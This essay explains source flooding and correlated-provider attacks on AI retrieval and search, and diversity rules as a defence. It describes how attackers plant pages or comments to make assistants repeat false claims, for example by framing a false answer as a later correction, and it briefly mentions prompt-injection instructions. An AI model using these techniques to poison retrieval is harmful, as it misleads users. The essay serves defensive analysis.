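# Source Flooding and Correlated-Provider Attacks on AI Retrieval, and Diversity Rules as a Defence

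## What source flooding is and how one operator can pass for many sources

Source flooding means publishing one claim through many websites, accounts or documents so that an AI system that searches before it answers finds the claim repeatedly and treats the repetition as confirmation. The usual target is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. Web search inside a chatbot works this way, as do many assistants that answer questions from a company's files.

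It is reasonable to trust a claim more when several sources repeat it, provided the sources are independent. If three strangers report the same fire, there is probably a fire, but three calls from one person using different names amount to a single report. On the open web, extra names are easy to create, and one operator can use a language model to write in a different style under each.

Counting sources can overstate the evidence even when every source is honest. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, imagines three analysts who all predict that a firm will default, one using its audited accounts, another using payment data from its banks, and the third using interviews with its suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction with different, detailed arguments, but all of them worked from one credit-rating report. Each group casts three votes, but the second group has only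 one piece of evidence. A defence against flooding has to handle both deliberate fakes and this honest duplication, because they can look the same from the outside. The defence discussed here is the diversity rule, which limits how much any one party can contribute to an answer.

### From a web page to a cited answer

A retrieval system first has to collect material. On the web, a program called a crawler fetches pages and follows their links to others. Google tells site owners that there is no central registry of web pages, so its crawlers find the vast majority of listed pages on their own. Inside a company, connectors copy wiki pages, support tickets and shared drives into one store, a step called ingestion. An outsider can add material at this stage by publishing a web page or, as a company's customer, by filing a support ticket that the assistant may later quote.

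Next the system builds an index. It cuts the documents into passages and stores each one for fast lookup, often as an embedding (a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together). Google also groups pages with similar content at this stage and picks one of each group, the canonical page, to show in results. An attacker who posts one text on six domains may therefore end up with one place instead of six. Rewording is the obvious way round. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, generated groups of six passages that support the same false answer in different words. A filter that compares word overlap flagged none of these groups, though it flagged every group of identical copies. (Google's own clustering may well do better than a word-overlap filter.)

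The system then ranks pages, often after rewriting the user's question into a search query. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Search* help page, ChatGPT typically turns a question into one or more targeted queries, sometimes sends them to partner search companies, and may send more specific ones after reviewing the first results. Google runs several related queries at once for its AI answers, a technique it calls query fan-out. An attacker who wants to rank well therefore has to guess queries that no user typed, and can write a page for each guess. Google's spam policy forbids creating pages this way when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers.

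The highest-ranked passages form the retrieved set, or top-k, where k is the number of places, for example ten. The small size of this set makes flooding practical, because an attacker has to outnumber only the honest pages in those ten places, not all the honest pages on the web. The basic version of Anthropic's *Web search tool* puts every search result into the model's context window, the text that the model can take into account at once, so nothing in that version filters out a planted page before the model reads it.

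Finally, the model writes its answer, usually with links to supporting pages. The links let a user see where a claim appeared but not who owns the pages, so six links to six domains look like six confirmations to the user as well.

The conditions for appearing in AI search answers are mostly technical. Google requires a page to be indexed and eligible to appear with a snippet, and ChatGPT's search answers require a site to allow OpenAI's search crawler. Neither condition establishes who runs a site or how many other sites they run. Google tells site owners that seeking inauthentic mentions across the web "isn't as helpful as it might seem", because its ranking favours good content and separate systems block spam, but it gives no figures to support this assessment.

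Research on attacks has also concentrated on the early steps. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences by the stage of the pipeline where each mainly acts. Forty-two of the attacks plant material before retrieval, but only four of the defences work at that stage, by checking the provenance or integrity of what enters the store. Most of the defences therefore act mainly after poisoned material is already in the index.

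### Source, operator, provider and origin

To say who is behind a set of pages takes four words, because four different things can connect them.

A source is anything that appears as one item of evidence, such as a page, site, account or feed. Its operator is the party that decides what appears there. A provider is a service that supplies many sources at once, such as a search index, social platform or news agency. The origin of a report is the observation, document or statement it ultimately derives from.

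Two local newspapers with one owner are two sources under one operator. If the owner orders a false story, both will carry it. Now take two newspapers with different owners that both print the same agency story. They have two operators and one origin, and they will be wrong together whenever the agency's reporter is wrong. Or take twenty people who post on the same forum. Here there are twenty operators and perhaps twenty origins, but one provider, and whoever controls the forum can delete or promote any of the posts, or alter them. (The forum cannot easily tell whether twenty accounts belong to twenty people either, so the count of operators may itself be wrong.)

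These connections are common in real news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. They treat this figure as a lower bound because many of the matching articles are missing from their sample. They then labelled 150 of the matching pairs by cause. Agency stories accounted for 52 pairs, shared ownership for 40, and syndication (licensed material from something other than a news agency) for 22. Eight pairs reproduced a press release and one came from an aggregator. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages.

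An AI assistant drafted those labels, so the exact split is somewhat uncertain, but two of the researchers labelled 100 of the study's pairs blind and agreed every time on whether a pair was dependent. They disagreed 16 times about why, and seven of those disagreements concerned newspapers in the same group that carried the same agency story. Such pairs share both an operator and an origin, so a defender who records only one kind of link per pair will also have to choose between two correct labels.

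The distinction also separates two kinds of attack. In the first, one operator sets up many sources. In the second, an attacker takes over something that many honest sources already depend on, such as an agency feed that dozens of newspapers print automatically. The second attacker needs no fake sites, and because the newspapers have separate owners, a rule that counts owners will count them all.

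### The Sybil attack

Computer scientists studied the problem of one party posing as many well before language models. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur at Microsoft Research, examined peer-to-peer networks, in which computers that do not know each other share work such as storing files. These networks protect themselves through redundancy, so if several machines each hold a copy of a file, one bad machine does no harm. This protection fails if the several machines are really one machine using several names. Douceur called forging multiple identities a Sybil attack.

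The paper separates entities, the participants themselves, from identities, the names under which they appear. A participant sees only identities, and can learn which belong to different entities from a trusted agency, its own tests, or other participants. Douceur examines how well the last two methods work without a trusted agency. The only direct test is to set the identities a task that one entity could not do alone, such as solving a batch of computational puzzles within a time limit. Four short proofs show where this fails.

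1. Any test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An attacker with 50 times that participant's resources can therefore pass it 50 times over and hold 50 identities.
2. If the tests do not all happen at the same moment, an attacker can pass one, free its resources and pass the next. The number of fake identities then has no limit.
3. Suppose participants admit a newcomer when q existing members vouch for it. Once attackers control q accepted identities, those identities can vouch for as many new fakes as the attackers like.
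4. Even a single attacker of minimal means gains from vouching if honest members run their tests at different times. It presents one identity to one group of q members, then another to the next group. With 300 honest members and q = 3 it ends up with 100 identities.

A system that can tolerate up to a third of identities being bad can tolerate only a thirtieth of participants being bad if each can hold ten identities. Douceur concluded that safety requires near-equal resources, simultaneous tests across the whole system, and more participants vouching for an identity than there are bad participants, and that these conditions are unrealistic for any large open network.

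The web fits this picture fairly well, with pages or domains as identities and the parties behind them as entities. Nobody tests all domains at once, and new ones appear every day. One apparent difference is that domain names do have an authority. Douceur noted that systems that identify machines by internet address or domain name rely implicitly on ICANN, the body that coordinates those names and numbers. But ICANN's system guarantees only that two domains have different names, and a defender needs a guarantee that they have different owners. Douceur also warned that an implicit authority can change without notice to those who rely on it. His example was a storage network whose security depended on internet addresses being scarce, just as a new standard was about to make them plentiful. A rule that counts domains is similarly vulnerable to a fall in the price of domains.

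A retrieval system has information that Douceur's participants lacked, such as ownership statements, registration records and the text of the pages. His proofs do not rule out using it, but they show that pages cannot establish that they come from separate sources just by being numerous and well behaved.

### Three ways to resist fake identities

Mohaisen and Kim (2013), in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*, sort the responses into trusted certification, tests of resources, and social networks.

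Certification, which relies on the trusted agency again, is the only approach that could eliminate the attack, but it is hard to carry out. Levine, Shields and Margolin observe in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* that the agency must make sure each entity gets exactly one identity, which in practice means manual or in-person checks, and must also find and revoke stolen identities. A register of verified publishers could do this for a few thousand newspapers, but it would not cover the blogs, forums and small company sites that fill many search results.

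One defence allows fake identities to exist but requires money or work for each identity. Levine and colleagues found that a recurring fee can make the cost of an attack grow in proportion to the number of identities in the system, while a one-time fee adds only a constant. Honest participants bear this burden too. *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2019) reduces it with an algorithm that adjusts the difficulty of computational puzzles. The algorithm keeps the attacker's identities below half of the total, provided the attacker has at most one eighteenth of the computing power. Under heavy attack, the honest participants' work grows only with the square root of the attacker's, so an attacker who does a hundred times more work forces the others to do about ten times more. Publishers don't solve puzzles for search engines, so on the web the burden has to come from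 domain fees, years of history and the work of running a site that people read.

Trust graphs use the links between participants, on the assumption that honest people connect densely with one another while an attacker, however many fakes it creates, can persuade only a few honest people to connect to them. Software starts from participants known to be honest and follows links at random for a few steps (10 to 15 in a network of a million, by the estimate that Mohaisen and Kim report). These walks seldom cross into the fake region. If a ranking instead depends only on the shape of the network, as in Google's original PageRank formula, an attacker can build a copy of the whole network out of fakes, and some fake will then rank as high as any real member. Trusted starting points prevent this but put newcomers at a disadvantage, since an honest new site with few links looks much like a fresh fake.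 Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, cites work in which attacks at the thinly connected edge of a network still defeated methods of this kind.

### How flooding differs from prompt injection and from a single false page

People often confuse source flooding with prompt injection, which can also reach the model through retrieved pages. A prompt injection can succeed with one page containing instructions to the model, such as to ignore the other results and recommend a certain product. These instructions may be hidden from human visitors. A defender can look for them or train the model to treat retrieved passages as information, not instructions.

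Neither measure stops flooding, because a flood page contains an ordinary statement that happens to be false. Xu and colleagues note that many defences against planted material look for passages that stand out, which fluent text that fits its surroundings does not. The evidence of a flood lies in the relations between pages, so a filter that examines pages one at a time has little evidence to use.

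The simplest attack is a single false page, and it works against some models. When Metales and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash one report of a lie about an invented person, the model accepted 93% of the lies. The smaller model phi4 accepted 21% after one report and 90% after three identical ones from different outlets. An attacker needs flooding against a system like phi4, which usually doesn't accept a claim after one report but does after several. Limiting each operator's share of the retrieved pages is not enough to protect a model that accepts single reports as readily as Flash did. Such a system also needs a quorum, a minimum number of separate operators that must support a claim before the system accepts it.

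### What a diversity rule changes

The main argument for a diversity rule is that it can make source flooding more expensive. Let p be the cost of one more page, d the cost of one more domain, and s the cost of one more operator that the defender cannot link to the others. Without a rule, an attacker pays about 6p to hold six places in the retrieved results. If each domain may hold only one place, the cost is 6(p + d), which is hardly more. If each operator may hold only one place, it becomes 6(p + s), where s can include separate registration, hosting and writing, and a believable history, all maintained for as long as the attack lasts.

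The size of s depends as much on the defender as on the attacker. If the defender compares only the names in domain registration records, s falls to the price of a registration that hides the name. Prost points out that, in reputation systems generally, limits on what each identity can do are effective only if identities have a cost. Some claims need no such limits because they can be checked directly. Levine and colleagues give the example of a thousand identities that claim to have factored a large number. Anyone can multiply the factors, so the thousand identities add no evidence. Flooding is worthwhile where the system cannot check the claim and counts sources instead.

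The example used from here on is a homeowner who asks an assistant whether a certain water filter removes lead. The system retrieves ten pages, and six of them are reviews that support the claim that the filter removes lead. The six reviews have different domains, names and wording, but one operator, M, runs them all. The other four pages belong to a testing laboratory (operator A), a consumer magazine (B), a city water utility (C) and a plumber (D), who all report that the filter does not remove lead. The false claim leads six to four if the system counts pages, but trails four to one if it counts operators.

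Lee and Kim tested something close to this layout. Their attacker could add passages but not change existing ones, and the model received six planted passages along with two that supported the right answer and two others. The five models tested, none of them recent, gave the attacker's answer on 16 to 22% of questions, compared with roughly 1% without the planted passages. Correct answers fell from 28–47% to 12–19%. The scoring required an exact match, which keeps all these figures low. On most of the remaining questions, the models declined to answer or gave another wrong answer. The homeowner, too, may get no usable answer from the assistant even if M never sells the filter.

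## Estimating how many pages an attacker needs

The water-filter question was easy to flood because only four honest parties had written about the filter. The number of pages an attacker needs depends mainly on how many honest parties have written about the subject and how many places the retrieved set has, and very little on the size of the web. A defender therefore has to estimate this number separately for each question, at least for a sample of the most important ones.

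### Counting honest operators and open places

Let h be the number of honest operators who address the exact claim at issue. A page about lead in drinking water does not count unless it reports on this filter. A defender can find h by running the question and the queries that the system generates from it, reading further down the results than the model does (say the first 50), and grouping the relevant pages by operator. Three articles from the testing laboratory count once, as do two newspapers that print the same agency story. For the homeowner's question, h is 4.

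Suppose each of these operators has one relevant page and the system retrieves k pages. Then k − h places are open, meaning only loosely related pages compete for them. With k = 10, six places were open, so M's six reviews could have reached the model even if they ranked below all four honest pages.

To outnumber the honest pages, an attacker whose pages all rank at the top needs min(h, k/2) + 1 of them, with k/2 rounded down. For ten places this gives:

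| Honest operators (h) | Open places | Pages needed to outnumber the honest ones | Must any of them outrank an honest page? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | No |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| 10 or more | 0 | 6 | Yes |

The number stops rising at six because six pages at the top leave room for only four others. More honest coverage still helps, since the attacker then has to outrank established pages and most attempts may fail. If a share r of the attacker's pages reaches the retrieved set, holding t places takes about t/r pages. Six places cost six pages if r is 1, and 600 if r is 1%. (This treats the pages as independent. Pages from one operator are not, and a search engine that catches one of them may drop the lot.)

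The table uses outnumbering as the attacker's target only for convenience. For a model that accepts a claim after a single report, as Gemini 2.5 Flash usually did, t is 1. If the system admits only one page per operator, the table counts operators instead of pages, and M could lead on its own only when h is 0.

### Data voids

Search engine researchers use the term "data void" for a topic on which reputable sources have published little. Whatever exists on the topic fills the results. Data voids correspond to the rows in the table where h is 0 or close to it.

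BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* explains how blog posts can steer chatbots and describes how the BBC reporter Thomas Germain got them to present him as journalism's leading hot-dog eater. Presumably nobody else had ranked journalists on this, so nothing contradicted him.

AI search products differ in how vulnerable they are to planted content. The marketing firm Ahrefs invented a luxury brand, published a story about it on the blogging site Medium, and then questioned eight AI search tools. The 2026 blog post *AI Search Is Being Infiltrated by Content Farms* reports error rates of 37 to 39% for Perplexity and Gemini and below 7% for ChatGPT.

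The same post describes a 2026 demonstration on Chinese television. Software wrote more than a dozen fake reviews, endorsements and rankings of an invented smart wristband and posted them to a set of accounts. An AI model recommended the wristband within two hours, and two major AI platforms included it in their lists of recommended wristbands within three days. This second-hand account does not show whether the attacker needed a dozen pages. One page might have been enough for a question that named the wristband, since nobody else had written about it. The extra pages probably helped with questions about the best smart wristbands, where they had to compete with pages from many honest operators.

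So a topic can be well covered while a particular question about it falls in a void. An attacker can create a void by inventing a name or phrase that only its own pages use. Lawfare describes disinformation that spreads specific terms through fringe outlets until AI systems that summarise the web repeat them. Voids also arise without an attacker. BGR reports Google's figure that about 15% of searches in 2025 had never been made before, though existing pages can often answer a new search.

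The value of h also varies by language, and can be large in English but tiny in Slovenian. Journalists at France 24 asked Microsoft's Copilot about a false rumour that a Dane had died in an attack on a flying school in Ukraine. According to Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA*, Copilot rejected the rumour in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian. A defender who serves several languages needs a separate count for each, and should check which languages the system searches in.

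### The dispute over the Pravda network

The largest field case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that republish material from Russian state media, influencers and officials in dozens of languages. The French agency Viginum traced the network's administration to one company in Russian-occupied Crimea, so its many sources have a single operator. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) put the network at 150 domains and cited an estimate of 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have few readers, and one English-language site had 955 visitors a month.

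NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the network. It gave each chatbot three prompts per claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22%, and gave no real answer in the rest.

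It is less clear how much of this the network caused. About 151 of the 450 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to the network's articles, so at least 95 of the false answers had no link to Pravda. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which explains some of the gap, but the network produces nothing original, so the same claims were also available elsewhere. The 33% figure measures how often chatbots repeated claims the network had spread, and the network's own contribution may be much smaller.

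*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* later in 2025, disputes the audit more directly. It objects that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, chose obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it. NewsGuard's scoring rule counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution. The researchers ran their own test in April 2025, entering 13 prompts into ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times each from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support the claim. About ten others presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives readers little warning.

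The most useful result for a defender is which prompts produced those 34 citations. Fourteen came from the five prompts borrowed from NewsGuard, and the other 20 came from prompts about details found only in Pravda stories. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. The network's pages appeared where h was near zero but not where many honest operators had written, as the table would predict.

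The researchers conclude that data voids explain the citations, rather than deliberate "grooming" of language models. Their evidence for voids is good but limited. I don't think it counts for much against deliberate manipulation, because a network that publishes millions of articles on details nobody else covers will show up in voids whether or not its owners planned it. A defender has to deal with the false page in the retrieved set either way.

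Reports from 2026 seem to conflict because each group asked chatbots different things. Pplware reports that NewsGuard repeated its test in January 2026 with five of the network's claims, and that chatbots repeated them half the time. By then the network had 370 sites and had published about six million articles in a year. Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes an analysis by the German broadcaster NDR, which found more than 800,000 articles on the network's German site but saw chatbots name the network as a source for only two of 30 questions.

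The biggest study covered a more ordinary subject, elections in Latvia and Sweden. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence published the study in November 2026, analysing 31,739 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews. The answers contained 4,531 citations of sources that the centre classed as hostile. Only 44 of these came from the Pravda network, so at most one answer in about 720 cited it. The assistants more often cited Russia's foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik and long-established Russian-language sites.

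People will therefore seldom encounter the network when they ask about an election, but may encounter it often when they ask about one of its own stories. An estimate of exposure needs to include both how likely the attacker's page is to appear for a given question and how often people ask that question. The NATO study also found large differences between languages. In Latvia, 34.6% of the answers in Russian cited at least one hostile source, compared with 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian.

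A small number of pages can also influence AI answers. The British think tank Demos drew 50 claims from only ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU and US sanctions, and put them to five models in three languages. The articles covered lurid subjects that mainstream media ignore. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6% of the answers handled the material in a way that could serve the propaganda, for example by repeating it uncritically, while 52% rejected or debunked the claims. All five models cited the group favourably at least once. OpenAI replied that the version of its model in the study was available only to developers and had since been retired.

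These studies concern pages that a chatbot finds when it searches, but a flood can also enter the text used to train future models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The effect on models is still uncertain, because the training data of the model that DFRLab could examine ended in December 2023, before most of these pages existed. That model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state outlet RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times, but it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. A diversity rule for retrieved pages cannot remove what a model has already learned, so the counts of places and pages here apply only to retrieval.

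### How many planted pages reach the model

Laboratory tests use a fixed collection of documents, so researchers can count exactly how many planted pages get through. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) shows that the size of the collection hardly matters, because a planted passage enters the top k results by being more similar to the question than the existing passage ranked k-th. In a collection of 100,000 documents, that existing passage scored about 0.68 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the planted items in the idealised form of the attack scored about 0.98. Three planted items therefore took three of the ten places, five took five, and ten took all ten. Adding a million documents on other subjects would not raise the score an attacker needs for this question.

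Pathak and Sharma then wrote ten ordinary-looking passages for each target question, all stating the same made-up answer. These took all ten places, and the answering model gave the made-up answer for 88% of the questions, compared with none without the planted passages. This is close to the worst case for a defender, since the model was small (Qwen2.5-7B) and saw no honest passages. The attack succeeded on far fewer questions in Lee and Kim's test, where two of the ten passages supported the right answer. The comparison is loose because the models and scoring differed, but it suggests that keeping even a couple of honest pages in the set helps a good deal.

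Fewer pages can also be effective. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted one, three or five pages for each of 623 questions from two test collections, using a retriever that combines two ranking methods. A single page reached the top ten for every question in one collection and for 89% in the other. Adding more pages mostly pushed honest evidence down the ranking. In the first collection, the share of questions with at least one relevant honest document in the top ten fell from 66% to 55% with five planted pages.

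Those pages contained the user's full question, which an outside attacker usually can't know, so Sung and colleagues also tried pages that shared only a few words with it. On 162 longer questions, at least one of five pages containing two randomly chosen words from the question reached the top ten 39.5% of the time. With four words, the rate was 89.5%. An attacker who knows the product's name and the usual complaint about it probably knows four words of the question.

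The researchers also tried a standard method of reordering results to favour passages that differ from one another, but it did not change the attacker's exposure.

One planted page may also be enough to change the answer. PoisonedRAG, a 2025 attack by Zou and colleagues, used several passages per question. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reran it with a single passage against a small Llama model that read five passages at a time. It succeeded on 34%, 33% and 14% of the questions in three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. The best newer attacks, also with one passage each, reached 82%, 82% and 60%. They improved by changing what the passage said. The strongest attack on two of the collections accepted the old answer and presented the false one as a later correction, so the honest passages seemed out of date. A defender who assumes that the attacker needs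 a majority of the retrieved passages will badly underestimate this kind of attack.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, started with ten real web pages for each of 1,000 questions and added up to 20 AI-written ones. When the added pages were fluent rewrites of the real ones and made up half of the pool, they held 68% of the top ten under keyword ranking and 76% when a language model did the ranking. At two thirds of the pool, they held about 80% under both. The answers stayed about as accurate as before, at roughly 68 to 70%, so a team that monitors only accuracy would not notice that most of the evidence now consisted of rewrites of the same few pages.

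Pages with deliberately altered facts did much worse, holding 14 to 24% of the top ten under keyword ranking and almost none when the language model ranked them. A small, cheap model wrote these pages without copying the real ones, so a more careful attacker could expect better results. Still, r evidently depends on the ranker, so a defender should measure it on the one in use.

Search products on the open web are harder targets than any of these collections. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, gathered 1,000 websites that had used old tricks such as keyword stuffing and link farms to get into Google's results. They ran the matching searches three times on each of nine AI search products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. The products kept 99.78% of the attacks out of their final answers.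 Retrieval stopped most of them, blocking on average 98.2% of the attacks that reached it.

Taken literally, that makes r about 1.8%, and an attacker who wants five places would need about 280 pages. The true figure for a flood could be quite different. Chen and colleagues collected sites from Google's first 50 results, and an AI search product that reads far fewer results would exclude many of those sites for that reason alone. They also counted an attack as successful only if the answer linked to the site, whereas a flood can succeed by changing what the answer claims. And these sites did not work together on one claim. When they built 450 test sites and tailored some of them to AI search, two techniques doubled the rate of manipulation over the baseline, which would halve the number of pages needed. Both the products and the attackers have changed since the tests, which used models such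 as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5.

It is safer to set r to 1 for a company's internal store, because customers can file documents there and no web-scale spam filter screens them. On the open web, r is probably much lower for well-covered questions, but the invented brand and wristband suggest that it can be high in a data void.

### Adding text to a page that already ranks

An attacker may not need any page of its own, because it may be able to post on pages that agents already retrieve. Deep-research agents are AI systems that run many searches and write a report from the results. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that these searches often return the same few pages, so running many of them may not dilute a single false page. The paper defines a page's recurrence as the share of related questions for which the agent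 retrieves it. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, platforms where anyone can post, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17 to 23% of the URLs that three open agents retrieved. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison topic, a recurrence of 1.

An attacker who adds a comment to such a page can target the whole topic without knowing how users will phrase their questions. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by altering search results before they reached the agent, so nothing false went onto the live web. With as few as 13 added words, the altered page reached the agent in 57 to 76% of runs. In those runs, the report mentioned the product or place that the comment promoted 38 to 51% of the time. Multiplying the ends of the two ranges suggests that a single comment would get its product or place mentioned in very roughly 22 to 39% of all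 runs. The simulation leaves out moderators, who might delete the comment before any agent read it.

404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that a Reddit forum on biohacking banned discussion of peptides because sellers' disguised promotion of them had become overwhelming. Triedman told the outlet that a short snippet is particularly convincing to a language model when it closely resembles the question. Reddit replied that it has detected and removed manipulated content for 20 years.

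When making the estimate, the defender should therefore also check who else can write on each honest page that the system retrieves. If the plumber's report on the water filter were a post in an open forum, M could reply underneath it that the filter works fine, and a system that attributes the whole page to the plumber would credit M's sentence to D. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, excluding such platforms stopped the attack but made the reports worse. Their lightweight filters on the retrieved text and on the finished reports did not reliably catch the planted comments.

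### Why a filter at ingestion misses a flood

A flood would be easiest to stop when its pages are being added to the index, before any user sees them. One proposed filter tests each new document against a set of sample questions and rejects it if it would be retrieved for too many of them, because a single page that appears for almost every question is a well-known form of attack. Pathak and Sharma show that a flood easily passes this test, because each of its pages answers one question, as an honest specialist page does.

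A filter can also compare new documents with each other and flag a batch whose members are too similar. This caught the crudest version of the attack, but an attacker who spread the pages out a little got past it. Even against a filter that combined several group checks, the attacker took 4.5 of the ten places on average, and 7.8 in a second collection from the general web. Large stores often divide their documents among several machines. If each machine checks only its own share, an attacker can spread the batch so that no machine receives more than one page.

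Pathak and Sharma then prove a limit for every filter that sees only the new documents and the sample questions. Let A be the distribution of attack batches and B the distribution of honest batches on a single topic. The total variation distance TV(A, B) is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. For any such filter:

share of attacks caught − share of honest batches wrongly flagged ≤ TV(A, B)

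If the distance is 0.03 and the operator tolerates false alarms on 1% of honest batches, no filter of this type can catch more than 4% of attacks. The attacker can also choose the attack that makes the distance smallest.

The proof is sound, but how much it matters depends on how small the distance is in practice, and the evidence on that is less general than the headline figure suggests. Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of batches, using every signal they could compute. It perfectly separated the attacks from ordinary honest batches, including batches on niche topics. It did no better than chance only against honest batches that the researchers had moved to the same region of the embedding space as the attacks. When the honest stream included such batches, the classifier caught 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. The result shows that an honest specialist upload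 could be indistinguishable from an attack, but not how often real uploads are. Each defender would have to check that against its own records.

The limit does not apply to a filter that uses information about who supplied a document, or to one that runs after the system has recorded which questions retrieve it. Pathak and Sharma built the second kind, a detector that looks for a cluster of recent documents that only a few distinct questions retrieve. When attacks on 300 questions were mixed with 300 honest new uploads, it caught every attack at the same 1% false-alarm rate.

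It has known weaknesses. An attacker can wait until the pages are no longer recent, target a popular question, or submit questions to simulate demand. Data voids probably cause the opposite problem, where a defender mistakes honest pages for an attack. The honest uploads in the test attracted many questions about their topic, but a small laboratory that publishes several pages on an obscure filter may wait months for its first reader. Until then, a defender can't tell its pages from an attacker's without finding out who is behind them.

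## Working out how much evidence related sources carry

Once a defender knows that some retrieved pages are connected, it has to decide how much evidence they provide together. Six related pages usually provide more evidence than one page but less than six independent ones. A short calculation gives a figure in between, but the result depends on how strongly the pages' errors are correlated, which the defender can't determine from the pages alone.

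### Two reports that agree

Suppose two reports support a claim that had an even chance of being true before either report was considered. Each report is 70% reliable, meaning it gives the right answer for 70% of true claims and 70% of false ones. Among 1,000 claims with the same starting odds, 500 would be true.

If the reports are independent, both will support 245 of the true claims (70% of 70% of 500) and 45 of the false ones (30% of 30% of 500). So 245 of the 290 claims that both support are true, and the right degree of belief in such a claim is about 0.845. If the second report copies the first, both will support 350 true claims and 150 false ones, so the right degree of belief is 0.70, the same as after one report.

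A system that has only the two reports can't tell which case it is in. Bara proves that no rule that uses only the reports can be right in both cases, even if it knows how reliable each report is. The proof is short. The rule gets the same input in both cases, so it must give the same output. The right answers are 0.145 apart, and no single number can be within 0.072 of both. Picking the answer at random doesn't help, because the expected errors in the two cases still add up to at least 0.145. For two reports of reliability p, the distance between the right answers is

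p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) − p

which never exceeds about 0.15. It grows quickly with more reports, though. Six agreeing reports that are 70% reliable justify a belief of 0.994 if they are independent, and still only 0.70 if five of them are copies.

Wording is still useful evidence despite the theorem. Two pages with the same odd typo probably have a common source, and Bara accepts that similarity can be a statistical sign of common ancestry. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that uses outside information, such as ownership records. A defender who knows how common copying is can also be right on average. If half of all pairs of reports are copies, a claim that both reports in a pair support is true about 75% of the time, so a system that always answers 0.75 will be wrong for both copied and independent pairs but right overall. This doesn't help against an attacker, who decides how many copies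 there are.

Adding more agreeing sources doesn't solve the problem. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) shows this for AI agents that pick out items for a human expert to judge. If the agents share a view of the items, as agents built on similar models might, their pattern of agreement is the same whether that view is right or wrong. In the paper's example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 papers and human experts accept 120. The nominations alone would fit equally well with the experts accepting none or all of the 200, so someone has to judge the papers to find out.

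*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) shows that if a system knows nothing about how two experts' information is related, then in the worst case no way of combining their probability forecasts beats ignoring both and answering 50%. The proof uses a contrived case in which each expert holds half of a clue, so that each can only answer 50%, although anyone with both halves would know the truth. A little knowledge of the relationship helps a lot. If the experts' information is independent once the truth is fixed, a scheme cited in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) has an expected squared error at most 0.026 above the best possible, compared with 0.25 above it in the worst case without that knowledge. The scheme uses the average of the two forecasts only to estimate how likely the claim was beforehand, and then combines the forecasts by Bayes' rule.

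### The effective number of sources

Copying and independence are the two extremes, and most related sources lie between them. Suppose one laboratory measures how much lead the filter removes, and m reviewers each publish a figure based on the laboratory's results. Each figure contains two errors: the laboratory's, which all the reviewers share, and the reviewer's own, perhaps from misreading a chart. Let a be the variance of the shared error (its typical squared size) and b the variance of each reviewer's own error. The correlation between any two reviewers' errors is then

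r = a / (a + b)

In this section, r always means this correlation, not the share of planted pages that reach the model. The derivation compares the m related figures with n independent figures of the same individual quality.

1. Averaging the m related figures leaves the shared error as it was but divides the variance of the reviewers' own errors by m. The average has variance a + b/m.
2. Averaging n independent figures divides everything by n. The average has variance (a + b)/n.
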